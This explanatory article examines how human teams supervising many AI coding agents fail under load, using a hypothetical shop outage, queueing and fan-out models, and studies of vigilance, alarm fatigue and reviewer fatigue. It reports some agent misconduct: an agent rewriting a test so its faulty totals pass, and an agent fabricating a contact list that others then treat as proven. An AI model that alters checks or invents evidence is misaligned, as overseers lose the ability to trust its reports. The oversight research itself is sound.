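# Cascading failure in human teams supervising many autonomous AI agents

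## What supervising many agents involves and how it can fail

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and sometimes asks a person for a decision. It plans a step, takes it, reads the result and plans again. This loop can run for hours without help, so one person can keep several agents at work at once, and a company can put a small team in charge of dozens. The people in such a team, called supervisors, watch the agents, answer their requests and stop them when necessary. A supervisor's span is the number of agents they cover at once.

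In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Ian Foster (2026) describes the change as a move from commanding to supervising. Someone who gives a computer commands sees each result before giving the next one. A supervisor of agents sees only part of what happens, often after it has happened, and Foster points out that the supervisor's attention is then the scarce resource. A shortage of attention can lead to a cascade, in which a supervisor who misses something may have more to deal with an hour later, or know less about it, and is then more likely to miss the next thing.

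### Gates, alerts and dashboards

In a hypothetical team, two engineers at an online shop, Ruth and Tomasz, share twelve coding agents. Each agent has its own task, such as rewriting the refund calculation or the customer emails, but all twelve change the same codebase. The engineers could supervise them in any of three common ways.

With approval gates, an agent must stop at certain points until a person allows its next action. Before an agent deletes a file or adds its work to the shared code, a request appears on Ruth's screen. She reads it, recalls what that agent was doing, judges the proposed step, and allows or refuses it while the agent waits. A gate lets a person stop an action before it happens, but the number of requests grows with the number of agents, and most are about harmless steps.

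With alerts on exceptions, the agents carry on unless a rule or a monitoring program detects something unusual, such as an agent that has spent its budget or opened customer records. Tomasz then has to decide whether the alert calls for a response and, if so, find the cause. Somebody must choose the alert threshold in advance, and Foster notes that this means weighing the disruption of interrupting a person against the risk of letting the agent continue. The absence of an alert is also hard to interpret, since it can mean that all is well or that the detector has missed something. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about chemical plants and other process industries, asked who notices when the alarm system is not working properly, and gave no reassuring answer.

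A dashboard or log shows a row for each agent, or a running list of actions, without requiring a response. The supervisor decides where to look and for how long, which suits an experienced person with time to spare. But the record of even one agent is long, since it includes the agent's written reasoning, the tools it chose and the plans it dropped. Summaries make the record readable but leave things out. People can also go through the record without paying attention. Plant managers used to make operators copy readings into a log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

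Most real teams would mix these. Ruth and Tomasz use gates for risky steps and keep a dashboard open beside them.

### A cascade, step by step

On an ordinary day each agent needs a decision about every forty minutes, and each decision takes two minutes. Twelve agents therefore produce eighteen requests an hour, or thirty-six minutes of work shared between two engineers. Utilisation, the share of a supervisor's time that requests take up, is 30 per cent, which leaves the engineers time to read each request properly.

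At two o'clock the test database fails. All the agents use it to check their code, and within five minutes ten of them have stopped at a gate. Their requests arrive together because they have one cause, which is why the daily average was a poor guide to the load. The requests are also unfamiliar, and a careful answer now takes five minutes instead of two. Ten answers take fifty minutes of work, so the last agent in the queue would wait twenty-five minutes even if no other requests came in. More requests do come in, and when Tomasz tells an agent to try again, it hits the same broken database and soon rejoins the queue.

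So the engineers skim the requests. Nearly every one asks to skip some tests because the database did not respond, and after the fourth, Ruth approves each in a few seconds. The refund agent's request has the same opening line and lists eleven skipped tests. Ten timed out, but one failed because the new code refunds the delivery charge twice. Ruth would have caught the error that morning, but now she approves the request, and the faulty calculation enters the shared code.

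Three other agents build on it. The agent that prepares the monthly accounts finds that its totals disagree with an old test and changes the test to match them, which removes a check that would have revealed the fault.

By three o'clock the database is working again, which should let the engineers recover, but Tomasz notices that the accounts look wrong. He has to untangle the work of four agents and find out which of the last hour's approvals anybody really read. Meanwhile, Ruth supervises all twelve agents alone. They would take up 60 per cent of her time even at the ordinary rate, and she also has the backlog to clear, so she skims more than before.

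A senior colleague was at her desk the whole time. Escalating the problem, meaning passing it to someone with more authority, skill or time, would have taken little effort at five past two. But the queue always seemed ten minutes from clearing, and explaining the situation would have used up some of those minutes. They called her at four, and she then needed a briefing from the two people who had the least time to give one. Bainbridge observed that plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A helper who arrives mid-crisis has not had that preparation.

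Mathematical models can address how long such a queue grows and how many agents one person can keep working (the fan-out). The example shows only the order of events and that no single decision need be foolish, since most sensible people would quickly approve the fifth near-identical request.

### Missed errors and cascades among agents

Suppose Ruth had approved the refund fault on a quiet day and a customer had complained the next morning. That error might have been expensive, but it would not have made her less able to supervise the other eleven agents in the meantime. In a cascade, the lapse gives the supervisors extra work or leaves them without information they need. A cascade may still waste only an afternoon, which is far less damage than a single missed error can do.

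Errors can also cascade among the agents themselves when the humans have plenty of time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes cascading reliability failures, in which one agent accepts another's faulty output and passes it on, from oversight saturation, in which agents act faster than people can review. Its example of how an agent's invention can spread comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025 an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, told to look the list up, created an empty file with a suitable name, and agents that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The humans had time to notice the error and repeatedly told the agents that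 there was nothing to find, but four agents searched for four days.

The two kinds of failure call for different remedies. A fixed format for what agents hand to one another may stop a false output from spreading, and it does little for a person with ten requests waiting. They can also join up, as they did at the online shop, where the refund fault passed from agent to agent and then came back to Tomasz as an hour of repair. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, had put the human half of this into a title well before there were coding agents to supervise: a surprise gives people more to think about and more to coordinate at the same moment. (Their "escalation" means the growth of demands, not a call for help.)

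### How attention and judgement give way

During the afternoon, Ruth lost what researchers who study pilots and plant operators call situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley's standard account calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. Ruth perceived at once that ten agents had stopped, but she took longer to comprehend that one broken database had caused all ten requests. She never projected that, within the hour, other agents would be building on code whose tests had been skipped. A dashboard can supply perception almost unaided, but comprehension and projection depend on knowledge that a person builds up by following the work, which is difficult when supervising many agents.

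Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without enough checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses; the others had only the gauges and the map. The aid failed to announce six of the hundred events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed the wrong advice 3.92 times on average, although the experimenter had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 81 per cent when it was really 94, so blind faith probably doesn't explain their errors. They still did better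 overall than the unaided group, with about 89 correct responses to 84, but their errors were concentrated where the aid failed. These were undergraduates doing a laboratory task, but a supervisor who accepts an agent's summary of its own test failures without checking it is making much the same mistake.

Quiet periods are also hazardous because of the vigilance decrement, the decline over time in a person's ability to detect rare but important signals. In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their task, in which people watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and reported the occasional double jump. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that detection fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour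 watch and more slowly after that. Bainbridge concluded that nobody can keep up effective watch for much more than half an hour when very little happens, which is a stronger claim than a decline in detection strictly supports. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of unresolved argument over whether watchers become less able to tell a signal from its background, become more reluctant to report one, or just stop looking for a while. Mackworth's practical findings have held up better. A telephone call, a break or feedback on performance reduced the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Ruth and Tomasz face this risk during the dull morning, before the database fails.

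Alarm fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alarms, which researchers attribute to exposure to many nonactionable alarms. These alarms call for no response, either because they are false or because the event does not matter. The definition is not settled. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) set out to harmonise the definitions in 32 publications and found that many offered only loose descriptions. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Somebody had silenced the blood pressure alarm. The staff resuscitated the patient, who did not recover as well as they had hoped. This single second-hand account cannot show how often such incidents happen.

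### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Bainbridge's paper has lasted because it explains why these weaknesses tend to occur in the same person at the same moment. A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and must also take over in the rare, hard cases when the automatic system fails. But manual skill fades without use, and people readily recall only the knowledge they use often, so the operator gets less practice in exactly the work that an emergency will demand. Bainbridge added that someone taking over a disturbed process should be more skilled and less loaded than average. She was reasoning from process control and laboratory psychology, not measuring a decline in particular operators, and her operator watched one plant. Someone supervising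 twelve agents is in a somewhat different position, because they get constant practice at answering requests but may get very little at writing the code that the requests are about.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend the argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that current agent design degrades the oversight it relies on, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue a goal and check the agent's steps at the same time. Repeated prompts cause approval fatigue, and people stop looking closely at what they approve. Agents also produce more material than anyone can read, so users rely on shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do. Over months, users lose some of the skill they need to spot a bad plan. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could create a feedback loop. If developers count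 approvals as successes, approvals from tired reviewers would train the system to produce more of the confident, easily skimmed summaries that such reviewers tend to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper argues from other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own. Those findings come largely from older automation, chatbot users and developers' accounts of working with coding agents. They support the individual links in the chain of failure better than the chain as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search engine results. They reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a long plan is still unfolding. That makes supervising agents harder, but people may still learn to do it.

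Adding staff is more likely to help if the main problem is overload than if it is lost skill. Ten requests arriving at once were enough to cause Ruth's bad afternoon without any loss of skill, and a third engineer at five past two might have prevented it. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, though, after a year of approving requests she would be more likely to miss the refund fault even with no other requests waiting, and extra staff with the same habits would not help much.

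### Where the evidence comes from

Mathematical models describe how queues behave when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. In laboratory experiments, volunteers supervise varying numbers of robots, drones or AI agents. Researchers have watched doctors in anaesthesia simulators handle a staged crisis from its first sign. They have also counted alarms and responses on hospital wards, and can use hospital records to compare patient outcomes when an anaesthetist covered one operating room with outcomes when an anaesthetist covered several. Evidence on AI agents themselves comes from usage records, surveys of the people who oversee them, and incident investigations.

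Most of the measured evidence comes from outside AI, partly because agents that can work unattended for hours are new, while hospitals have recorded staffing and deaths for decades. Companies also have little reason to publish their failures. Reid and colleagues find that real-world data on agent failures are scarce, because public databases collect the dramatic cases and the subtler ones that firms discover internally mostly go unreported. Older settings such as hospitals are imperfect substitutes. Patients in neighbouring operating rooms do not build on one another's treatment, as agents do on shared code, so hospital data can show how a wide span affects the supervisor but very little about how an error spreads between the things supervised. However, a coding agent can often be paused with little harm, which is not true of a patient under anaesthetic.

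## Mathematical models of an overloaded supervisor

A company that wants to put one person in charge of many agents needs to know roughly how many that person can supervise. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI systems, treats the number a person can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many mistakes as an open research question. Robotics researchers have had formulas for a similar limit for more than twenty years. The simplest ignores the time robots spend waiting for the supervisor's attention. Later models add waiting, then chance, then the effect of a backlog on the supervisor.

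### Fan-out

In 2003 two computer scientists, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from a robot that its operator has stopped watching. It does well for a while, and then it meets an obstacle or drifts off course. Its neglect time is how long it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again. One robot therefore takes up a fraction of the operator's time equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is that fraction turned upside down:

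fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An agent that works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention takes up 2 of every 22 minutes of a supervisor's time, so one supervisor has time for 11 such agents. At the online shop, where each agent needed a 2-minute decision roughly every 40 minutes, the same arithmetic gives about 20 agents per engineer, while Ruth and Tomasz had 6 each.

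Longer neglect times and shorter interaction times both raise the fan-out, but Olsen and Goodrich warned that a higher fan-out is not always an improvement. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but it gets less done. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might run for hours, but writing the instructions could use up all the time saved. A coding agent that needs a three-page brief has the same drawback.

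Olsen and Wood tested the formula in 2004, in *Fan-out*, with students who guided simulated robots through mazes to find targets. The first volunteers were paid the same regardless of performance, and some hardly tried, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. They used three types of robot that differed in how well they could get round obstacles. For each type, they measured the average number of robots moving and how long a robot kept moving after a command. Dividing that time by the average number moving gives an estimate of interaction time. If the formula is right, the estimate should be the same for all three types, because their controls were identical. In the first set of races the estimates were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, with no statistically significant difference, although the average number of moving robots rose from 1.5 for the simplest type to 5.1 for the most capable.

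The formula fitted a later set of races less well. Olsen and Wood varied the speed of one type of robot, and as it slowed down, the number of robots that a student kept moving rose from 1.6 to 4.4. The estimated interaction time also rose, from 2.5 to 3.5, although the controls had not changed. They explained that interaction time has several parts. The operator looks over all the robots and picks one, recalls what it was doing, works out what is wrong, and gives a command. Looking over the robots and recalling what each was doing take longer when there are more of them, so interaction time grows with the number of robots, but the formula treats it as fixed.

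Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting robots run unattended, and got times well above those seen in use, where operators stepped in early because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to cope. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out people achieve falls further below that limit as the gap between belief and ability grows. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the fan-out people achieved.

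The simple formula has already failed as a forecast of what people achieve, but it may still be useful as an upper limit. A supervisor who kept more agents working than the measured times allow would be evidence against that limit. This could happen if one message answered several agents at once. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, points out that the older models allow only for one-to-one interaction.

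### The time that agents spend waiting

The fan-out formula also takes for granted that the supervisor turns to each agent at the moment it stops. With eleven agents on irregular schedules that would be remarkable luck. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, distinguished three reasons why a drone may be left waiting. Its operator may be working out what to do about it, which is the interaction wait. The operator may be busy with another drone, which is the queue wait. Or the operator may not have realised that it needs help, which they call a wait due to loss of situation awareness. The interaction wait is already part of interaction time, so they added the other two to the bottom of the fraction:

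fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queue wait + unnoticed wait) + 1

With a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, fan-out falls from 11 to 6 if problems go unnoticed for an average of 2 minutes.

To see how long such waits are, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission, in two half-hour sessions. Interaction waits averaged 82 seconds and queue waits 35 seconds, but waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. These made up 63 per cent of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. For the harder sessions, including the waits in the formula lowered the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on which of four scheduling aids people had. The smallest fall, 36 per cent, came with the most automated aid, which armed and fired weapons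 by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another aid flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each aid, so the percentages are rough.

Unnoticed problems probably matter less with approval gates than with a dashboard, but supervisors using gates still need time to remember what an agent was doing. Cummings and Mitchell call this cognitive reorientation and count it as part of the interaction wait. They could not measure it separately because their software recorded when someone selected a drone but not when they understood its situation.

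The revised formula adds a drone's waiting time to the operator's working time, even though the operator may be doing nothing while an unnoticed drone circles. Cummings and Mitchell include the waiting time because the operator should have been attending to the drone during it. The added terms therefore penalize delay rather than describe how the operator spends time, and Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an accurate prediction. One could test the limit by giving people more drones than it allows and seeing whether the drones still perform acceptably. Cummings and Mitchell kept the number at four throughout, so the limit cannot be tested with their data.

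The formula is also circular when used for planning. It takes the queue wait as an input, but the wait depends on the number of agents, which the formula is supposed to calculate.

### A queue with one supervisor

Queueing theory can calculate the wait instead of taking it as given. The relevant model is an old one that engineers used for mechanics who look after several factory machines. One supervisor oversees N agents. Each agent works, stops to ask for a decision, and does nothing until it gets one. The supervisor answers requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Each working agent makes requests at rate a, and the supervisor can answer them at rate m. Working times and answering times are both exponentially distributed, so many are short and a few are long, and an agent that has worked for an hour is no more likely to ask in the next minute than one that has just started.

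Suppose n agents are stopped, counting the one that the supervisor is dealing with. The other N − n are working, so new requests arrive at the rate (N − n)a, while answers go out at the rate m. Over a long period the number of stopped agents must rise from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so the probability of n + 1 stopped agents is the probability of n multiplied by (N − n)a/m. Applying this rule repeatedly, starting from zero, gives every probability in terms of P0, the probability that no agent is stopped and the supervisor is idle. Since the probabilities must add up to one,

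P0 = 1 / (sum over n from 0 to N of [N!/(N − n)!] × (a/m)^n)

The supervisor is busy for a fraction 1 − P0 of the time and so answers m(1 − P0) requests per minute. Shared among N agents, that is one answer per agent every N/(m(1 − P0)) minutes. Subtracting the agent's average working time leaves the average time from a request to a finished answer:

mean response time = N/(m(1 − P0)) − 1/a

Subtracting the answering time, 1/m, gives the wait before the supervisor starts on the request. The results below are for agents that work 20 minutes on average and need 2 minutes of attention.

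| Agents | Supervisor busy | Mean wait before service | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 0.9 minutes | 4.4 |
| 11 | 84% | 4.3 minutes | 8.4 |
| 20 | over 99% | 18 minutes | 10.0 |

If agents stopped in strict rotation, the supervisor could handle exactly eleven and none would wait. Irregular timing alone makes the average request wait more than twice as long as it takes to answer. Going from eleven agents to twenty adds less than two agents' worth of work, because nearly all the extra capacity is lost to waiting. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators' performance suffered when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, the supervisor crosses that threshold between eight and nine agents, well below the fan-out.

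Some requests wait much longer than the average. With eleven agents, about one in eight waits more than ten minutes. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, sensibly proposes comparing the wait with the time during which an action can still be easily undone. If the wait is longer, escalating to a person is too slow to help, however capable the person is. The comparison matters most for alerts, since an agent at an approval gate has not yet acted.

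In the queue *SARC* uses, requests keep arriving at the same average rate no matter how many are already waiting. For five agents, this version gives a mean wait of 2 minutes instead of 0.9. At ten agents, requests arrive as fast as the supervisor can answer them, and the queue grows without limit. In the factory model, a stopped agent makes no further requests, so the queue grows more slowly as it gets longer. The same is true of an approval gate but generally not of an alert system, where agents keep working and can produce more alerts. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that continually reassigns tasks to military units. The number of items each officer has to monitor depends on how fast the system produces them, not on how many officers there are, so officers have the least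 time to intervene when operations are busiest.

Many agents fall between these two cases. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model agents that can stay busy while a question is pending. These agents can do work that doesn't depend on the answer or keep looking for the answer themselves, and they withdraw the question if they find it. An agent with other work to do can sensibly ask early, since it loses little time by waiting. Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule based on each agent's own situation can always choose the best question to answer next, because the best choice depends on what all the other agents are waiting for. Answering questions in order of arrival, as in the factory model, is therefore only a convenient assumption.

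The spread of answering times matters as well. In Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, the model is a queue of AI-assisted tasks that need human review, with requests arriving at a steady average rate, and the standard result for such a queue is

mean wait = [u/(1 − u)] × [(1 + c²)/2] × mean answering time

where u is utilisation and c is the standard deviation of the answering times divided by their mean. Take a supervisor who is busy half the time and needs 2 minutes per request on average. If every request takes exactly 2 minutes, the mean wait is 1 minute. If nineteen requests in twenty take 1 minute and the twentieth takes 21, the average is still 2 minutes, but the mean wait is almost 6. Reviewing agents' work may well look like this, with a run of harmless steps and then one that takes a third of an hour to untangle. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that an AI tool can reduce the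 average human time per task and still lengthen the queue.

### Why a shared cause defeats an average

All these queueing models rest on the assumption that agents need help independently of one another, which was false at the online shop. Suppose eleven agents use the same test database and all stop when it breaks. If the supervisor spends two minutes on each, the first agent gets help at once, the last waits 20 minutes, and the average wait is 10 minutes. At the five minutes that a careful answer needed during the shop's outage, the last agent would wait 50 minutes.

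If the agents stopped independently, all eleven would be stopped together for roughly one minute in every 15,000, or about a minute in 32 eight-hour days. If they share a database, all eleven stop every time it fails. An outage barely changes the averages that a manager would use for planning. Eleven agents make about 200 requests in an eight-hour day, and one outage adds at most eleven, or about 5 per cent. The average time to answer a request need not change at all. The outage changes how many requests arrive together, which the formula does not take as an input because it assumes that the agents stop independently.

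None of these models allows for a supervisor who recognises the common cause, which Ruth was slow to do, and clears the twenty-minute queue by pausing all eleven agents with one instruction.

Anyone with a log of request times can check the assumption of independence by counting the requests in each ten-minute period. If agents send requests independently, the variance of those counts should be no more than roughly their average. A much larger variance would mean that the requests come in bunches and that the calculated waits are too short. Hospital records of operating rooms show demand bunching in this way.

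### Feedback and the tipping point

The models so far assume that the supervisor works at the same speed and with the same care however long the queue is. Bartolucci and Vivo let the care vary. In their model, a longer review catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and some of the missed errors come back to the same team as repair work. Each minute spent checking one item delays everything behind it, so checking adds more total waiting time as the queue lengthens. They show that a rational reviewer responds by letting more items through unread and reading the rest more briefly, which is roughly what Ruth did.

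Skimming shortens the queue only if the reviewer's share of the extra repairs takes less time than skimming saves. Suppose a two-minute review misses a serious error once in a hundred times, a one-minute review misses one three times in a hundred, and each missed error takes the reviewer an hour to repair. Including repairs, the longer review then takes an average of 2.6 minutes per item and the shorter one 2.8. Skimming saves a minute per item now but adds an average of 1.2 minutes of repairs later, so it is tempting during a backlog but makes the next one worse.

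*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) describes a more drastic kind of feedback. It examines how ordinary problems, each of which people know how to solve, can accumulate and end in disaster. One of its cases is the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. Problems had accumulated for the crew of one aircraft, though none was especially unusual. The crew had been diverted from their destination, were close to their legal limit on working hours, and were dealing with a narrow runway, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages.

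In Rudolph and Repenning's model, interruptions collect in a stock of pending work. New interruptions add to the stock, and only those that people handle correctly leave it. Stress is the speed at which people would have to work to clear the pending interruptions in the time they want to take, divided by their normal speed. A little stress makes people work faster, but beyond a certain level it slows them down because they have more to keep in mind, lose sight of the whole situation and fix their attention on the wrong things. Beyond that level, the more interruptions are pending, the more slowly people resolve them.

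As the stock of interruptions grows, the rate of clearing rises above the rate of arrival, peaks and then falls. The tipping point is the stock size at which the rate of clearing falls back to the rate of arrival. Just below it, people still clear interruptions faster than new ones arrive, and the stock returns to normal. Once the stock passes the tipping point, interruptions arrive faster than people can clear them, so the stock grows, stress increases and clearing slows further. The system then collapses even though nothing unusual is arriving any more.

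In Rudolph and Repenning's simulations, an organisation recovered when the rate of interruptions rose by 100 per cent for one minute, but collapsed when the rate rose by 120 per cent for one minute. In another pair of runs, the average rate was the same but the second run had twice the variability. The organisation survived the first run. In the second, it coped for almost an hour and then failed within a few minutes. A system that already runs close to capacity is normally near its tipping point, so a smaller shock will make it collapse.

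A queue of eleven agents at approval gates has a maximum length, but it can remain stuck at a high level. Suppose the supervisor needs two minutes per request when four or fewer agents are stopped, and five minutes when more are, because every answer then involves rereading and second thoughts. After the database failure, the supervisor works slowly and the queue shrinks from eleven stopped agents to seven. The four working agents then produce one request every five minutes between them, which matches the slowed supervisor's rate. The queue stays at about seven on average, long after the database has recovered, until requests happen to slow enough for the supervisor to catch up. Without the database failure, the same agents' queue might have stayed short all day. Taking five agents out of the queue for half an hour would help more than urging the supervisor to hurry.

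The weakest part of the model is the curve that links stress to performance. It comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law, which began with mice that received electric shocks while learning a maze. Critics doubt that the finding replicates in other settings and that "stress" means the same thing from one study to the next. Rudolph and Repenning reply that studies of people working under severe time pressure do tend to show the curve, and that a tipping point requires only that unresolved problems accumulate and that enough of them eventually slow people down. This is a reasonable defence of the existence of a tipping point, but it gives little indication of where that point lies. The 100 and 120 per cent figures come from the simulation and are no guide to a real team. The cases behind the model were also disasters or failures, so they cannot show how often teams with as much pending work came through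 unharmed.

The models also assume that people discover errors immediately. The refund fault at the online shop went unnoticed for about an hour, during which Ruth would have seemed to be doing well if judged by her number of approvals. A test of the model would need to compare the number of correct answers per hour, including corrections made later, with the number of requests pending at the time. The test would rule out a tipping point within the observed range if the rate leveled off but never fell as the backlog grew, or if teams returned to their usual speed after every burst of requests, however large.

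### A reviewer who tires

In Rudolph and Repenning's model the burden is the work still to be done. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead makes it the work already done. A software guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. A lower threshold sends more actions to the reviewer, which sounds safer. But the reviewer in Turan's simulation tires according to a formula:

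reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The reviewer's reliability is 100% up to capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, and reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review. After 65 reviews, it stays at 20%, so the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

Turan ran this reviewer on 125 actions, of which 83 needed at least a person's approval and so counted as dangerous. When the guard escalated everything, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. When it escalated only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, some because the guard didn't escalate them and some because the tired reviewer missed them. Escalating everything also let more through at other capacities. With a capacity of 10, it let through 69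 per cent, compared with 56 per cent at the best setting. With a capacity of 50, the figures were 39 and 22 per cent.

Under the formula, escalating 64 per cent of actions means 80 reviews, which are worth about 52 by a fully alert reviewer. Escalating everything adds 45 reviews that are worth only about nine more, and many of them come before a dangerous action, which then reaches a more tired reviewer. The case for escalating less depends on how well the guard tells risky actions from safe ones. If its scores were no better than chance, each extra review would still catch some danger, and escalating everything would be best.

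The study used a simulated reviewer rather than human participants. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from it. The 125 actions were hand-picked to emphasize hard cases, and Turan alone decided which were dangerous. The high percentages partly reflect the guard's poor performance on those cases, so Turan claims only the general pattern, in which safety improves with more escalation up to a point and then worsens. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue, because the formula includes only the number of reviews, not the time between them. Sixty reviews spread over a month therefore tire the reviewer as much as sixty in an hour.

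An experiment could replace the assumed curve with a measured one. Researchers would plant known dangerous actions at different points in long review sessions, vary the number of waiting requests separately, and record how many of the dangerous actions each reviewer caught. If reviewers caught as many at the hundredth review as at the tenth, Turan's curve would be wrong. If a short break restored their performance, the curve would at least need a term for rest. Varying the queue would also help distinguish between the two accounts of overload, because Turan's formula predicts that a person with nothing waiting will perform poorly after a hundred reviews, while Rudolph and Repenning's predicts normal performance.

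## Controlled experiments with people in charge of several robots or AI agents

Experiments can test whether reviewers lose accuracy because of the reviews they have already done or the requests still waiting. An experimenter can give some people eight machines to supervise and others sixteen, keep everything else the same, and attribute any difference in errors to the number of machines. Engineers and psychologists have done this for more than twenty years with missiles, drones and vehicles. Early experiments with AI agents have mostly varied what the supervisor sees rather than the number of agents.

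### Missiles and driverless cars

US Navy crews can redirect the Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile in flight, unlike earlier versions, so somebody has to watch the missiles in the air and decide which to divert when an urgent target appears. Forty-two Navy personnel did this job in a two-screen simulation with 8, 12 or 16 missiles, while also handling side tasks of varying difficulty. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on all three objective measures of performance, and their situation awareness fell. Air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

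The missile results also supported the 70 per cent utilisation threshold used in the queueing example. That threshold is more useful than the number of missiles for planning a team of AI agents, because missiles and coding agents need attention at very different rates.

The effect of span was not consistent across experiments. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) gave 42 University of Virginia students the same three loads, with or without an extra decision aid. The aid helped, but the results did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. Whether an operator can manage sixteen missiles may therefore depend on the operator and the display.

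People can also perform worse when they supervise too few machines. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched between three and nine simulated driverless vehicles in suburban streets modelled on Coventry, England. They passed any vehicle that seemed to need help to a separate remote operator. Earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise ranged from two to twelve, partly because most experiments also had people take over the controls, which can last from a few seconds to several minutes. In the 2025 study, participants' situation awareness was best with five vehicles and their monitoring was best with five to seven. They could cope with temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance.

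With only three vehicles, participants tended to micromanage. They often misjudged which situations needed a person, and they handed over vehicles that would have been fine. In other simulations, operators of unmanned vehicles who had very little to do tended towards about the same level of busyness however light their load was. A company that reduces the number each supervisor watches, to be safe, may therefore get more interventions but not better ones, and each needless handover takes up the recipient's time. No participant watched more than nine vehicles, so the experiment cannot show at what number monitoring breaks down.

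### False alarms and missed alarms

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is assuming nothing is wrong when no alert sounds. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments, with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Each person flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched for system failures, with help from an automatic alert that was sometimes wrong. People dealt with system failures less well when the alert gave false alarms, and did worse at their other tasks when it missed failures.

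Eye-tracking records help explain this. Wickens and Dixon compared alerts that missed failures with alerts that gave false alarms, both right only 60 per cent of the time. When alerts missed failures, people looked at the ground less because they also had to watch the gauges. People who got false alarms were slower to look at the gauges when the alert sounded.

Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were largely separate, which would let a designer choose which task to sacrifice. A further experiment cast doubt on this conclusion. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. Each completed 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of them. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. A third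 group's alert caught every failure but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told participants in advance which errors to expect.

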